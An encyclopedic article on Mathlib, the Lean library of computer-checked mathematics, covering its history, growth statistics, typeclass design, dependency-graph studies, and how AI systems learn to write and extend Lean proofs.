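# Mathlib as a store of mathematical knowledge that AI systems might extend

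## Lean, computer-checked proof and the origins of Mathlib

Mathlib is a library of mathematics that a computer can check. Its contributors write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Volunteers started the library in 2017. The mathematician Thomas Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that by October 2026 it held 2.5 million lines of code and nearly 300,000 theorems. Anyone who proves something new in Lean can import Mathlib and cite a result such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead of proving it again.

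AI systems now write Lean much faster than people built Mathlib. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was about five times the length of Mathlib and took 11 days to generate. Mathematicians and AI researchers therefore disagree about what Mathlib is now for. AI systems might extend it, outgrow it, or still need it as the Lean code that people have read and vouched for. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly Lean checks.

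### Formal proofs and journal proofs

A proof in a journal is an argument that convinces experts. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply and cites other papers, whose proofs the reader mostly takes on trust. "We rely on the reputation of the author," the mathematician Patrick Massot said in Quanta Magazine's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* (2020), about work so long that nobody had managed to check all of it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck," in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on.

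People disagree about how much this matters. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue that the gap between proof in theory and proof in practice endangers mathematics' standing as an exact science. In the 2026 talk *Introduction to Mathlib*, Michael Rothgang, a member of the project, grants that new papers may contain mistakes but thinks the foundations of the various fields are solid, and that mathematicians find the mistakes when they try to reuse the results.

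Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do this by hand in principle, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary in practice. Formalisation, which means writing known mathematics in this form, used to take a great deal of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. A formal proof establishes only that a result is correct. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, pointed out to the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that journals also have to ask whether a result is interesting.

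### A theorem about primes, line by line

The home page of Lean carries a short example. It begins with a definition, in which `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n
```

Read from left to right, the line means that a natural number n is prime when n is greater than 1 and (`∧`), for every k (`∀`), if k is greater than 1 and smaller than n, then k does not (`¬`) divide (`∣`) n. The arrow means "implies". On the home page, an English comment above this line describes a prime as having "no trivial divisors". It should read "no non-trivial divisors", since every number n has the trivial divisors 1 and n. Lean ignores comments, so the mistake doesn't affect the mathematics and Lean's checks won't catch it.

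The theorem comes next, with some variables renamed for readability. It states that any number above 1 is divisible by some prime:

```
theorem exists_prime_factor :
    ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n := by
```

Here `∃` means "there exists", and everything between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The word `by` opens the proof:

```
  intro n h1
  by_cases hprime : IsPrime n
  · grind [Nat.dvd_refl]
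  · obtain ⟨d, _⟩ : ∃ d, 1 < d ∧ d < n ∧ d ∣ n := by
      simp_all [IsPrime]
    obtain ⟨p, _, _⟩ := exists_prime_factor d (by grind)
    grind [Nat.dvd_trans]
```

The line `intro n h1` picks an arbitrary n and gives the name `h1` to the assumption that n is greater than 1. The `by_cases` line splits the argument in two, according to whether n is prime. If it is, n is its own prime factor, and the third line completes this case with `Nat.dvd_refl`, the fact in Lean's library that every number divides itself. If n is not prime, then by the definition of "prime" it has a divisor d strictly between 1 and n. For n = 12, d might be 4. The proof then applies the theorem to d, which yields a prime p dividing d (here 2), and finishes with another library fact, `Nat.dvd_trans`: if p divides d and d divides n, then p divides n. Lean allows the proof to use the theorem it is proving because d is smaller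 than n, so the repeated applications must eventually stop. This is ordinary mathematical induction written as recursion.

Commands such as `intro`, `simp_all` and `grind` are called tactics, and each builds part of a proof automatically. The person or AI system supplies the plan, and tactics fill in the routine steps. Tactics have improved a good deal. Quanta Magazine reported that at a 2020 workshop, an experienced user took 20 minutes to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, using a search tactic to look up library theorems. The tactic `grind`, which completes most of the proof above, arrived only in August 2025.

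### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In most programming languages, a type is a label for a kind of data. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and the compiler rejects a program that divides it by a word. Lean also uses types for mathematics, following an idea that logicians call propositions as types. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, so Lean's kernel checks a proof by confirming that the term has the right type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every n, …" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof about that number. The theorem above is a function with two inputs, a number and a proof that the number exceeds 1. The second-last line of its proof calls the theorem itself, with `d` as the number and `(by grind)` as the proof that `d` exceeds 1.

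A false statement is also a type, but it has no terms. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem whose author forgot that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ then has the solution a = b = c = 0, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it would.

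Tactics are large programs that people revise constantly. A tactic only produces a term, which the kernel then checks from scratch, so a faulty tactic makes a proof fail rather than letting a false theorem pass. The kernel is therefore the program that users have to trust. Because it can also have errors, other programmers have written independent replacements. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* runs these checkers on a 112-million-line export of the entire library, and the fastest accepts all of it in 63 seconds. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to release by February 2027 a command that lets any user recheck a project with several kernels.

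Every chain of proof ends in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Beyond the rules of its type theory, Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that provably has one, and it implies the axiom of choice of ordinary set theory. `Quot.sound` makes equivalent things equal in a quotient, the construction by which mathematicians treat different expressions, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as one object. Typing `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms it depends on, and Rothgang advises reviewers of a formalisation to check that no others appear.

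Mathematicians trained in set theory lose little by switching to type theory as a foundation. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

### From Automath to Mathlib

The hope of reducing mathematics to mechanical rules is older than computers. Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness opens by remarking that mathematicians had already formalised large parts of their subject. Jeremy Avigad (2021) began a talk on Lean, *Formal mathematics, dependent type theory, and the Topos Institute*, with that line. According to *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026), in 1967 Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath, software that already treated propositions as types, and a 1973 presentation by Andrzej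 Trybulec led to Mizar, which has a set-theoretic foundation. Isabelle followed in 1986 and Coq, now called Rocq, in 1989.

In 1994 an anonymous group published the QED manifesto, which called for one computer system to hold all important mathematical knowledge in checked form. No such system was built. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk later partly blamed an unsolved "sociological puzzle", in a passage that Buzzard (2020) copied into the Lean community's online chat. No library had both many authors and good organisation. Mizar's library, Coq's contributed proofs and Isabelle's archive had many authors but were not well organised, while HOL Light's library was orderly but had few authors. Wiedijk proposed all of undergraduate mathematics as a first goal and estimated that it would take more than a hundred work-years.

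Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for checking software. Mathematicians took it up and sent so many requests that de Moura, as one of them told Quanta Magazine, "got a bit sick of having to manage the mathematicians" and suggested they keep a separate repository. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) recounts that they moved much of Lean's core library into this repository, Mathlib, in the summer of 2017, and that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl at Carnegie Mellon University led it at first. From early on the contributors wanted a single library in which every part works with every other part, whereas Coq's users had each defined the objects their own project needed, often in incompatible ways.

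The community then had to translate everything it had written, because Lean 4, a redesign of the language, could not run Lean 3 code. According to the Lean FRO's chronology, the community opened a repository for the new version in May 2021 and finished the port in July 2023.

### Size and contents

Figures for Mathlib's size vary with the method of counting. Floris van Doorn's *2 million* (2025) announced in the community's chat that the library had reached two million lines on 28 October 2025. Buzzard replied that over 300,000 of them were blank, and another member ran a line counter on the main folders and found about 1.25 million lines, excluding blank lines and comments. The Lean community's year-end review, *2021*, gives both kinds of count, and the table lists them separately. The headline figure for June 2024 comes from the Lean FRO, and the one for August 2025 comes from *Growing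 Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Lines, headline count | Lines without blanks and comments | Theorems | Definitions | Contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | | 15,000 | | | | The mathlib Community |
| December 2019 | | 140,085 | | | 73 | The mathlib Community |
| December 2020 | 455,152 | 284,441 | 44,038 | 15,437 | 132 | Lean community |
| December 2021 | 745,259 | 473,644 | 72,847 | 24,861 | 209 | Lean community |
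| June 2024 | 1.56 million | | | | over 300 | Lean FRO |
| August 2025 | 1.9 million | | | | | Baanen and colleagues |
| October–November 2025 | 2 million | about 1.25 million | | | | van Doorn |
| August 2026 | | | 285,000 | 135,000 | 770 | Rothgang |
| October 2026 | 2.5 million | | nearly 300,000 | over 100,000 | over 700 | Hales |

Rothgang adds that Lean generates many of the definitions automatically, so the steep rise in that column is probably partly an artefact. Some human-written formal libraries are larger than Mathlib. Baanen and colleagues put Mizar's at 3.7 million lines and Isabelle's archive at 4.8 million, though about half of the archive's articles verify particular algorithms. On *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, Wiedijk's running list of a hundred well-known theorems, Lean has 83, while HOL Light and Isabelle have 95 each.

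Mathlib has grown unevenly. In December 2019 its topology folder had over 17,000 lines and its algebraic geometry folder had 194. In October 2020 it had almost no complex analysis or differential equations, and nobody could even state one of the Millennium Prize problems in it. Yet by then Buzzard, Massot and Johan Commelin had used Lean to define perfectoid spaces, a celebrated research concept of the 2010s, by combining more than 3,000 other definitions. Massot called the contrast between this work and the gaps in Mathlib "a bit ridiculous".

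According to Lean's page about Mathlib, the library now covers algebra, analysis, combinatorics, dynamics, geometry, number theory, probability, logic and some theoretical computer science. Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, judges that it covers most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics. It also has gaps that a mathematician might not expect. Buzzard noted in November 2026 that Mathlib still lacked definitions of most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups.

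Volunteers still write Mathlib, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in after review. Two funded organizations work alongside them. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization) in July 2023 to develop the language. It is funded by philanthropy and planned to last five years, after which a permanent foundation is meant to take over. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, launched in September 2025 with $5 million from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets. It is legally a programme of the charity Renaissance Philanthropy (Nash, 2025).

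### How language models learn to write Lean

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable, with the aim of lowering the sum of −log p(next token | text so far). Lean code is also text, so a model trained on Mathlib learns the names of its theorems and the habits of its authors.

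Training of this kind teaches a model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for results. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. Scoring is the hard part for proofs in ordinary prose, because somebody has to judge whether a long argument holds. In Lean, a proof scores 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if it does not. If 3 attempts out of 100 pass, the model can learn from those 3 even if no human has ever proved the theorem. If none pass, it learns nothing from that problem, so developers need a large stock of formal statements, including some easy enough to start on. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof with reinforcement learning in Lean and trained it on Mathlib, and in 2024 the system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

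General-purpose models have since become good enough at Lean to do the formalising themselves, which is called autoformalisation. Taylor had taken about ten hours of classes in Lean and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the room. In February 2026, Taylor and a colleague began trying autoformalisation on research papers, and within a month they had two of their joint papers in Lean. The code was extremely poor at first but much better by November. By then, more than a dozen others in their research community had autoformalised their own papers.

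## How Mathlib's definitions and theorems fit together

A proof can combine theorems by different authors only if the theorems are about the same objects. Mathlib's contributors therefore keep one official definition of each concept, state theorems about it as generally as is useful, and prove small lemmas about it that later proofs can cite. Lean uses typeclasses to determine whether a general theorem applies to a particular object, such as the integers. Typeclasses record that an object has a structure, such as that of a group.

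### One definition and many lemmas

The example on Lean's home page defines its own notion of a prime, `IsPrime`. Nobody can use that theorem together with Mathlib's results until someone proves that `IsPrime` agrees with Mathlib's `Nat.Prime`. The official definition isn't the one that schools teach:

```
def Nat.Prime (p : ℕ) := Irreducible p
```

An element is irreducible when it has no multiplicative inverse and, whenever it equals a product of two factors, one of them has an inverse. Among the natural numbers only 1 has an inverse, so the irreducible numbers are the primes. `Irreducible` also applies to polynomials, and a general theorem about irreducible elements applies to prime numbers too.

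Most users never need this definition, because they can use Mathlib's lemmas instead. `Nat.prime_def` gives the familiar description, in which p is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and p. `Nat.Prime.dvd_mul` is the fact that a prime divides a product exactly when it divides one of the factors. Contributors call such a set of lemmas an API, the programmers' term for the part of a program that other programs may rely on. If maintainers change the definition, they have to prove these lemmas again, but proofs that cite only the lemmas mostly still work. Similarly, Mathlib builds the real numbers from Cauchy sequences of rational numbers (sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close together), but a proof about derivatives can ignore those sequences.

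Most proofs are short because they can cite so many small lemmas. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 79,910 proofs written with tactics. The median proof had two tactic steps, and 39% had only one.

### Stating theorems generally

A vector space is a collection of vectors that one can add together and multiply by scalars from a field, such as the real numbers. A module satisfies the same axioms, but its scalars can come from any ring, such as the integers, where division isn't always possible. Mathlib therefore defines only modules, as Baanen (2022) explains in *Use and abuse of instance parameters in the Lean mathematical library*. To talk about a vector space V over K, a user declares that K is a field, that V is a commutative group under addition and that V is a K-module. Every theorem about modules then holds for V without a second proof.

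Isabelle's analysis library is less general than Mathlib in the scalars it allows. Its typeclasses take only one type at a time, so they can't describe a relation between arbitrary scalars and arbitrary vectors, and the library uses only real numbers as scalars. The mathlib Community reported that Mathlib's manifolds can be built over the real numbers, the complex numbers or the p-adic numbers that number theorists use.

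Limits are another example. A calculus course separately defines the limit of a sequence, the limit of a function at a point, one-sided limits and limits at infinity. Mathlib covers them all with one definition, `Filter.Tendsto`, which uses an abstract notion of "approaching" called a filter. Mathlib therefore needs only one theorem about the limit of a composite function, while a library with separate definitions would need a version for each combination of limit types.

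Contributors generalise only when they have a reason to. Martin Dvořák, a Mathlib developer interviewed in ISTA's *A Centralized Database of All Math* (2024), works from specific problems in a branch of mathematics towards the most broadly applicable version of each concept. Baanen notes that in 2022 the library had no class for a commutative multiplication that has a 1 but need not be associative, since nobody had needed it. An intermediate class like this is fairly easy to add later.

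Generality also makes results harder to find. A newcomer who looks for a definition of "vector space" will not find one, and in 2022 contributors were discussing an abbreviation to help such readers. Someone looking for a fact about integers may have to search among facts about groups, rings or ordered sets.

### How Lean applies a general lemma

In Lean, the integers ℤ are a type, and a typeclass lists the operations and laws that a type needs in order to carry some structure. Classes build on one another. Three of the classes for multiplication, slightly simplified, are:

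```
class Semigroup (G : Type*) extends Mul G where
  mul_assoc : ∀ a b c : G, a * b * c = a * (b * c)

class MulOneClass (M : Type*) extends Mul M, One M where
  one_mul : ∀ a : M, 1 * a = a
  mul_one : ∀ a : M, a * 1 = a

class Monoid (M : Type*) extends Semigroup M, MulOneClass M
```

`Mul` supplies a multiplication with no laws. `Semigroup` adds the associative law, `MulOneClass` adds a 1 that leaves every element unchanged, and `Monoid` combines them. These structures build on one another through the keyword `extends`, which also registers rules with Lean, called instances, such as "every monoid is a semigroup". An instance can also be a concrete fact, such as "ℤ is a commutative ring". Whoever writes one of these has to define the operations and prove the laws.

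Here is a lemma that Mathlib proves once for all monoids. If b is a left inverse of a, and c is a right inverse of a, then b and c are equal:

```
theorem left_inv_eq_right_inv {M : Type*} [Monoid M] {a b c : M}
    (hba : b * a = 1) (hac : a * c = 1) : b = c := by
  rw [← one_mul c, ← hba, mul_assoc, hac, mul_one b]
```

The tactic `rw` replaces one expression with an equal one. It turns c into 1 * c, then (b * a) * c, then b * (a * c), then b * 1, and finally b. The proof uses only the monoid laws.

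The brackets show where each input comes from. The user supplies the inputs in round brackets, which are the two equations. Lean infers the inputs in curly brackets from those equations and finds the input in square brackets, `[Monoid M]`, by searching its instances.

Suppose the two equations are about integers. Lean infers that M is ℤ and works backwards to find an instance of `Monoid ℤ`. ℤ is a monoid if it is a semiring (a ring that may lack negatives), a semiring if it is a ring, and a ring if it is a commutative ring. Mathlib contains an instance that makes ℤ a commutative ring, so the search succeeds and the lemma applies to ordinary multiplication of integers.

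If the equations are about polynomials with integer coefficients, written ℤ[X], the search needs one more kind of step. One successful route is:

```
Monoid ℤ[X]
  ⇐ MonoidWithZero ℤ[X]   a monoid with zero is a monoid
  ⇐ Semiring ℤ[X]         a semiring is a monoid with zero
  ⇐ Semiring ℤ            polynomials over a semiring form a semiring
  ⇐ Ring ℤ                a ring is a semiring
  ⇐ CommRing ℤ            a commutative ring is a ring
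```

The third step replaces a question about polynomials with a question about their coefficients. For polynomials whose coefficients are themselves polynomials, Lean uses the same rule twice. Nobody has to prove the lemma again for these polynomials or for square matrices, which also form a monoid.

The integers are also a monoid under addition, with 0 in place of 1. Lean's classes for multiplication can't cover this case directly, because a ring has both operations and Lean must keep them apart. Mathlib therefore has a parallel set of additive classes. Tagging a lemma `@[to_additive]` generates a translated copy, in this case `left_neg_eq_right_neg`, which states that if b + a = 0 and a + c = 0, then b = c. Li and colleagues found the tag on 13,664 declarations (named items such as definitions, theorems and instances). Together with their copies, these make up about 12% of the declarations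 in the source code.

A true statement can still make a bad instance. For example, "every commutative group is a group" matches any search for a group, whatever the type. Van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis (2020), in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics*, explain that contributors wanted Lean to try more specific instances first, such as those for a particular construction, because a specific instance that matches is almost always the right one. They also describe the rule "if M is a module over R, then R is a ring", which would be unworkable as an instance because whenever Lean had to show that R is a ring, it would have to search for a module with nothing to indicate which M to try.

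The search now has much more to cover. In December 2019, a file that imported all of Mathlib had 386 classes and 4,256 instances available. By February 2022, Baanen counted over 600 classes and over 8,000 instances, and in February 2026, Li and colleagues found 1,817 classes and 24,947 instances. Lean 4 has a redesigned search, but it still reports failure only after trying every possibility.

Baanen and colleagues describe one way contributors have reduced the search. Mathlib used to have one class for ordered commutative monoids, another for linearly ordered ones, and two more for groups, so each new kind of order multiplied the number of classes. Contributors replaced these combined classes with separate assumptions that M is a commutative monoid, that M has an order, and that the two are compatible. Statements became longer, but Lean no longer searched through every combination. Li and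 colleagues cite compilation speedups of 6% to 19% from this kind of change.

### Two routes to the same structure

`Monoid` inherits one multiplication from `Semigroup` and another from `MulOneClass`. If these were different operations, the associative law would apply to one and the identity law to the other, and the result would not be a monoid. Lean users call this pattern a diamond, because the inheritance paths split and meet again. Lean 4 handles it automatically by storing the `Semigroup` part whole and copying from `MulOneClass` only the fields that `Semigroup` lacks, so there is a single multiplication.

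Other diamonds need more thought from Mathlib's contributors. A metric space has a distance between any two points, and the distance determines a topology, which specifies the open sets and hence which functions are continuous. For two metric spaces X and Y, one can get a topology on the pairs X × Y either by defining a distance on pairs and taking the topology it determines, or by combining the topologies of X and Y. A textbook writer proves that the two results are the same and then stops distinguishing them.

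When Lean checks whether an instance fits, it unfolds definitions and computes, but it does not search for a theorem connecting two different expressions. Structures that agree in this stricter sense are called definitionally equal. If the two topologies were equal only by a theorem, a lemma about one could fail to apply to the other, although a mathematician would see no difference.

The mathlib Community solved this by storing a topology inside every metric space, along with a proof that it is the one the distance determines. For X × Y, whoever writes the instance stores the combined topology and gives the textbook proof once. Both routes then lead to the same stored topology, and Lean can check that they agree.

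Diamonds cause trouble only for data, such as operations, distances and topologies, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. So two routes to the fact that multiplication is associative can't conflict, as long as they are about the same multiplication.

### Names, imports and tagged lemmas

Instance search supplies structures, but a person or AI system still has to find the right theorem. Theorem names in Mathlib usually describe the conclusion, so an experienced user can often guess them. For example, `mul_comm` is the theorem that a * b = b * a. Any hypotheses follow the word `of`, so `lt_of_le_of_lt` is the theorem that a < c follows from a ≤ b and b < c.

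A name may also have parts separated by dots. In `Nat.Prime.dvd_mul`, the prefix `Nat.Prime` is a namespace, which groups facts about one concept. If `hp` is a proof that p is prime, Lean can find the theorem from `hp.dvd_mul`. Contributors often rename things, but according to Baanen and colleagues, the old name keeps working for several months, with a warning that gives the new one.

Namespaces are separate from files, which Lean calls modules (unrelated to modules in algebra). The namespace `CategoryTheory` spans 977 files. Each file starts with a list of imports and can use only what those imports make available. Importing a file usually also brings in everything that file imports, so a short list can give access to thousands of files. Since November 2025, an author can also make an import private, so that it isn't passed on to files that import theirs. Many users avoid choosing individual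 files by writing `import Mathlib`, which loads the whole library.

Authors can also attach tags that make a lemma available to a tactic. The tag `@[simp]` marks an equation as a rule for simplification. The tactic `simp` replaces instances of the equation's left-hand side with the right-hand side until no rule applies. Given the rule a + 0 = a, it reduces x + 0 + 0 = x to x = x, which is true by definition. Li and colleagues found the tag on 40,223 declarations, 17% of those in the source code.

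The tactic `grind` instead assumes that the goal is false and tries to reach a contradiction. It keeps track of which expressions must be equal, and when part of a tagged theorem matches an expression it already has, it adds what the theorem implies. The proof on Lean's home page gives `grind` a lemma explicitly, in `grind [Nat.dvd_trans]`, but the tactic can use lemmas tagged `@[grind]` without being given them in the proof.

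Tags save work, but a tactic's result can then change when someone edits another part of the library. After a new lemma gets the `simp` tag, an old call to `simp` may simplify an expression further than its author expected. If the next step is an `rw` that needs the expression `simp` used to produce, the proof breaks. Baanen and colleagues describe an automatic check that warns authors about such combinations.

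### Tracing the infinitude of primes

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines a declaration's direct dependencies as the declarations named in its statement or proof term. Following these dependencies recursively gives a theorem's dependency closure, which is everything the kernel must have checked before it can accept the theorem. This process always ends because Lean doesn't allow references to later declarations.

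Mathlib's theorem on the infinitude of primes, `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, states that for every n there is a prime p ≥ n. The proof is close to Euclid's. Let p be the smallest factor of n! + 1 that is greater than 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Then p is prime. If p were smaller than n, it would divide n!, and since it also divides n! + 1, it would divide 1, which no prime does.

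The step "it would divide n!" leads back through this chain:

```
Nat.exists_infinite_primes     for every n there is a prime p ≥ n
Nat.dvd_factorial              if 0 < m ≤ n, then m divides n!
Nat.factorial_dvd_factorial    if m ≤ n, then m! divides n!
Nat.dvd_trans                  if a divides b and b divides c, a divides c
Nat.mul_assoc                  (a * b) * c = a * (b * c)
Nat                            the type of natural numbers
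```

This is one of many chains, and it leaves out a few steps near the end, such as the distributive law. The type `Nat` has two constructors, zero and "the next number after n", and Lean derives the principle of induction from them. The last three entries are in the basic library that comes with Lean, not in Mathlib.

The statement of the theorem has dependencies too. It uses `Nat.Prime`, which is defined using `Irreducible`, which in turn requires a `Monoid`. This ancient theorem therefore depends on the `Monoid` class and on the instance that makes the natural numbers a monoid.

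A complete list of dependencies contains much that a mathematician would never mention. Li and colleagues give the example of `Nat.add_left_comm`, which states that a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) and has eight direct dependencies. Two are mathematical (the commutative and associative laws), three are basic facts about equality, and three connect the symbol + to addition of natural numbers.

### The network of dependencies

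Li and colleagues mapped the dependencies across the whole of Mathlib, using the version of 2 February 2026. They made each declaration a node in a graph and linked it to every declaration it uses. They made a second graph of the imports between files, and grouped declarations by namespace to see how well names match the dependencies.

The main graph has 308,129 declarations, of which 79% are theorems, and 8.4 million links, or about 27 per declaration. Lean inserted 74% of the links while interpreting notation and finding instances, so a mathematician would recognise only a minority of them. The remaining links, about 7 per declaration, come from what people wrote. These are probably more useful to an AI system learning which lemmas go together, since the others mostly reflect how Lean works.

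The declarations are spread over 7,563 files. A typical file has a few dozen, so a person who has found the right file can read through it. But finding one related file is rarely enough, because only 10% of the links are between declarations in the same file.

Namespaces are not much better as boundaries. Li and colleagues report that 50.9% of links go from one namespace to another, but this figure is low because the total includes the 30% of links they could not classify for lack of file information. Among the rest, about 73% cross between namespaces. When they count every link and use only the first part of each name, they get 78%. Someone who searches only under `Nat` for a lemma about natural numbers will therefore miss much of what a proof is likely to use. This is partly because Mathlib states many facts about natural numbers more generally, as facts about monoids or ordered sets.

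The imports are an even weaker guide. For each import, Li and colleagues calculated the share of the imported file's declarations that the importing file uses directly. The median was 1.6%. In 37% of cases it was zero, and the import served only to bring in other files. Indirect imports accounted for 92% of the dependencies between files. A search program that looked only at directly imported files would miss most of what it needed, while searching everything in scope would return many irrelevant results. These figures may change as more authors use private imports.

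Li and colleagues also ranked declarations by number of incoming links, as a measure of centrality. `OfNat.ofNat` is first, with 89,936. It interprets numerals, so Lean inserts it wherever someone writes a number such as 2. `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, is second, with 69,580. The Chinese Remainder Theorem isn't in the top 100. More substantial mathematical concepts appear further down, such as categories (44,487 links), the real numbers (26,637) and topological spaces (25,310).

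Other measures of centrality produce different rankings. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, gives more weight to links from important nodes and ranks the constructor for categories first. A measure based on how well nodes bridge distant parts of the graph ranks the construction of the real numbers highly, since it connects algebra to analysis. None of the three measures mathematical depth. A search engine that ranked results by raw link counts would put Lean's machinery above the theorem the user wanted.

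A theorem with a low citation count can still be useful. Within Mathlib, 45% of the theorems are never cited. Some of these are final results that people wanted for their own sake, and others are there for libraries that import Mathlib and build on it. Many are automatically generated additive copies. In some namespaces that consist largely of such copies, between 80% and 92% of the theorems are uncited.

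Mathlib's dependencies reflect the traditional branches of mathematics to some extent. Li and colleagues ran an algorithm that groups closely linked declarations without using their names, and the largest groups roughly matched subjects such as algebra, category theory and analysis. Category theory was the clearest case, with 97% of its declarations in one group. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), grouping declarations by namespace scored 0.71 against grouping them by file, but only 0.34 against the algorithm's groups. A program that follows dependencies can therefore find related results that names and folders would not suggest.

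### Why the counts differ

Other studies count roughly 350,000 to 460,000 items in Mathlib. The library's growth explains only part of the difference. *Compression is all you need* (2026), a study of how Mathlib's definitions shorten its proofs, counted 463,719 items in a version from October 2025, more than three months older than the version with 308,129.

Most of the difference comes from what Lean generates automatically. When someone defines the natural numbers by giving zero and the next-number operation, Lean also creates `Nat.rec` (the induction principle), a tool for splitting into cases, and a proof that zero is not the next number after anything. The compression study included these items and the basic definitions from Lean's own library because its aim was to expand every definition down to its simplest parts. Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) were building tools for searching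 mathematics, so in *TheoremGraph* they kept declarations that people might want to use and removed most of the generated ones. This left about 351,000 declarations in versions from early 2026. Their graph has 9.3 million links, again 26 or 27 per declaration.

Li and colleagues' data also give other totals. Lean's internal records for the same version list 499,732 named items, while a program that read the source files found 235,586 declarations. The Lean community's undated *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, or 328,061 in all. A count of source declarations is closer to the number of things worth searching for, because few people need to look up items that Lean generated for internal use.

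## The case that a checked library lets AI go beyond human proofs

People already knew how to prove almost everything in Mathlib before anyone wrote it in Lean. Some AI researchers nevertheless expect libraries like it to let AI systems prove things that people haven't. In their view, a library gives a model enough to start writing its own proofs, and a proof checker can then identify the valid ones without anyone reading them. The model trains on those, becomes able to prove harder statements, and repeats the process.

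Loops like this predate today's language models. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) mentions experiments in 2005 and 2006 with MaLARea, a program that alternated between proving theorems and learning from its proofs. The claim that such a loop could lead to general intelligence came later.

### Szegedy's argument for translating mathematics

Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an AI system could acquire general-purpose reasoning by learning to formalise mathematical text. In a longer draft from July 2019, he predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and that the best chance of achieving this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

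Szegedy chose mathematics because its methods apply to anything people can specify precisely, including computer programs and physical models. A system that could learn to reason in any branch of mathematics should be able to do the same in any science, once someone has formalised it.

In a draft, Szegedy gives three objections to building a system that works only with formal statements and never reads prose, although such a system would be simpler to build. Developers would need a wide range of formal statements to train and test it, and few existed. The system might also invent its own web of definitions, an "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. And people would have to formalise every new subject by hand. A system could perhaps explore on its own if it had a precise measure of which statements are interesting, but Szegedy knew of none, and noted that what interested mathematicians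 a century ago may look trivial now. He thought the safest course was to train on the whole of human mathematics. Since almost all of it exists only as prose, the system would have to translate it into formal statements.

Szegedy expected translating and proving to improve each other, because a better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument and a better translator supplies more statements for the prover to practise on. But the draft also describes how this feedback loop could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start it. Mistranslations might enter the training data and make the next translator worse. The system might accumulate false statements that it could never prove, or it might master one subject and get no further.

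Szegedy thought that translating papers directly into formal statements was unlikely to work, because the meaning of a sentence in a paper can depend on definitions in a textbook that the paper cites. The draft instead proposes using a neural network to turn a picture of the page into a list of numbers. The list estimates where the correct formal statement lies in a space that places similar statements close together. A prover would then work forwards from theorems it already had, looking for a non-trivial theorem near that point. If it found one, the system would treat it as a probable translation and train on it.

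All of this needs a library to start from. Szegedy reported that most people with experience of large formalisation projects considered the existing library more important than the choice of logic. In 2019 Szegedy judged that Lean had no significant library yet, so the draft recommended HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle instead.

### Bengio and Malkin's measure of a good library

Szegedy had left open what makes a theorem interesting. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed an answer in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024; the preprint lists Malkin as Esmeralda S. Whitammer). They suggest that a good library is a compressed summary of everything provable. It should be short, but a great many provable statements should follow from it in only a few steps.

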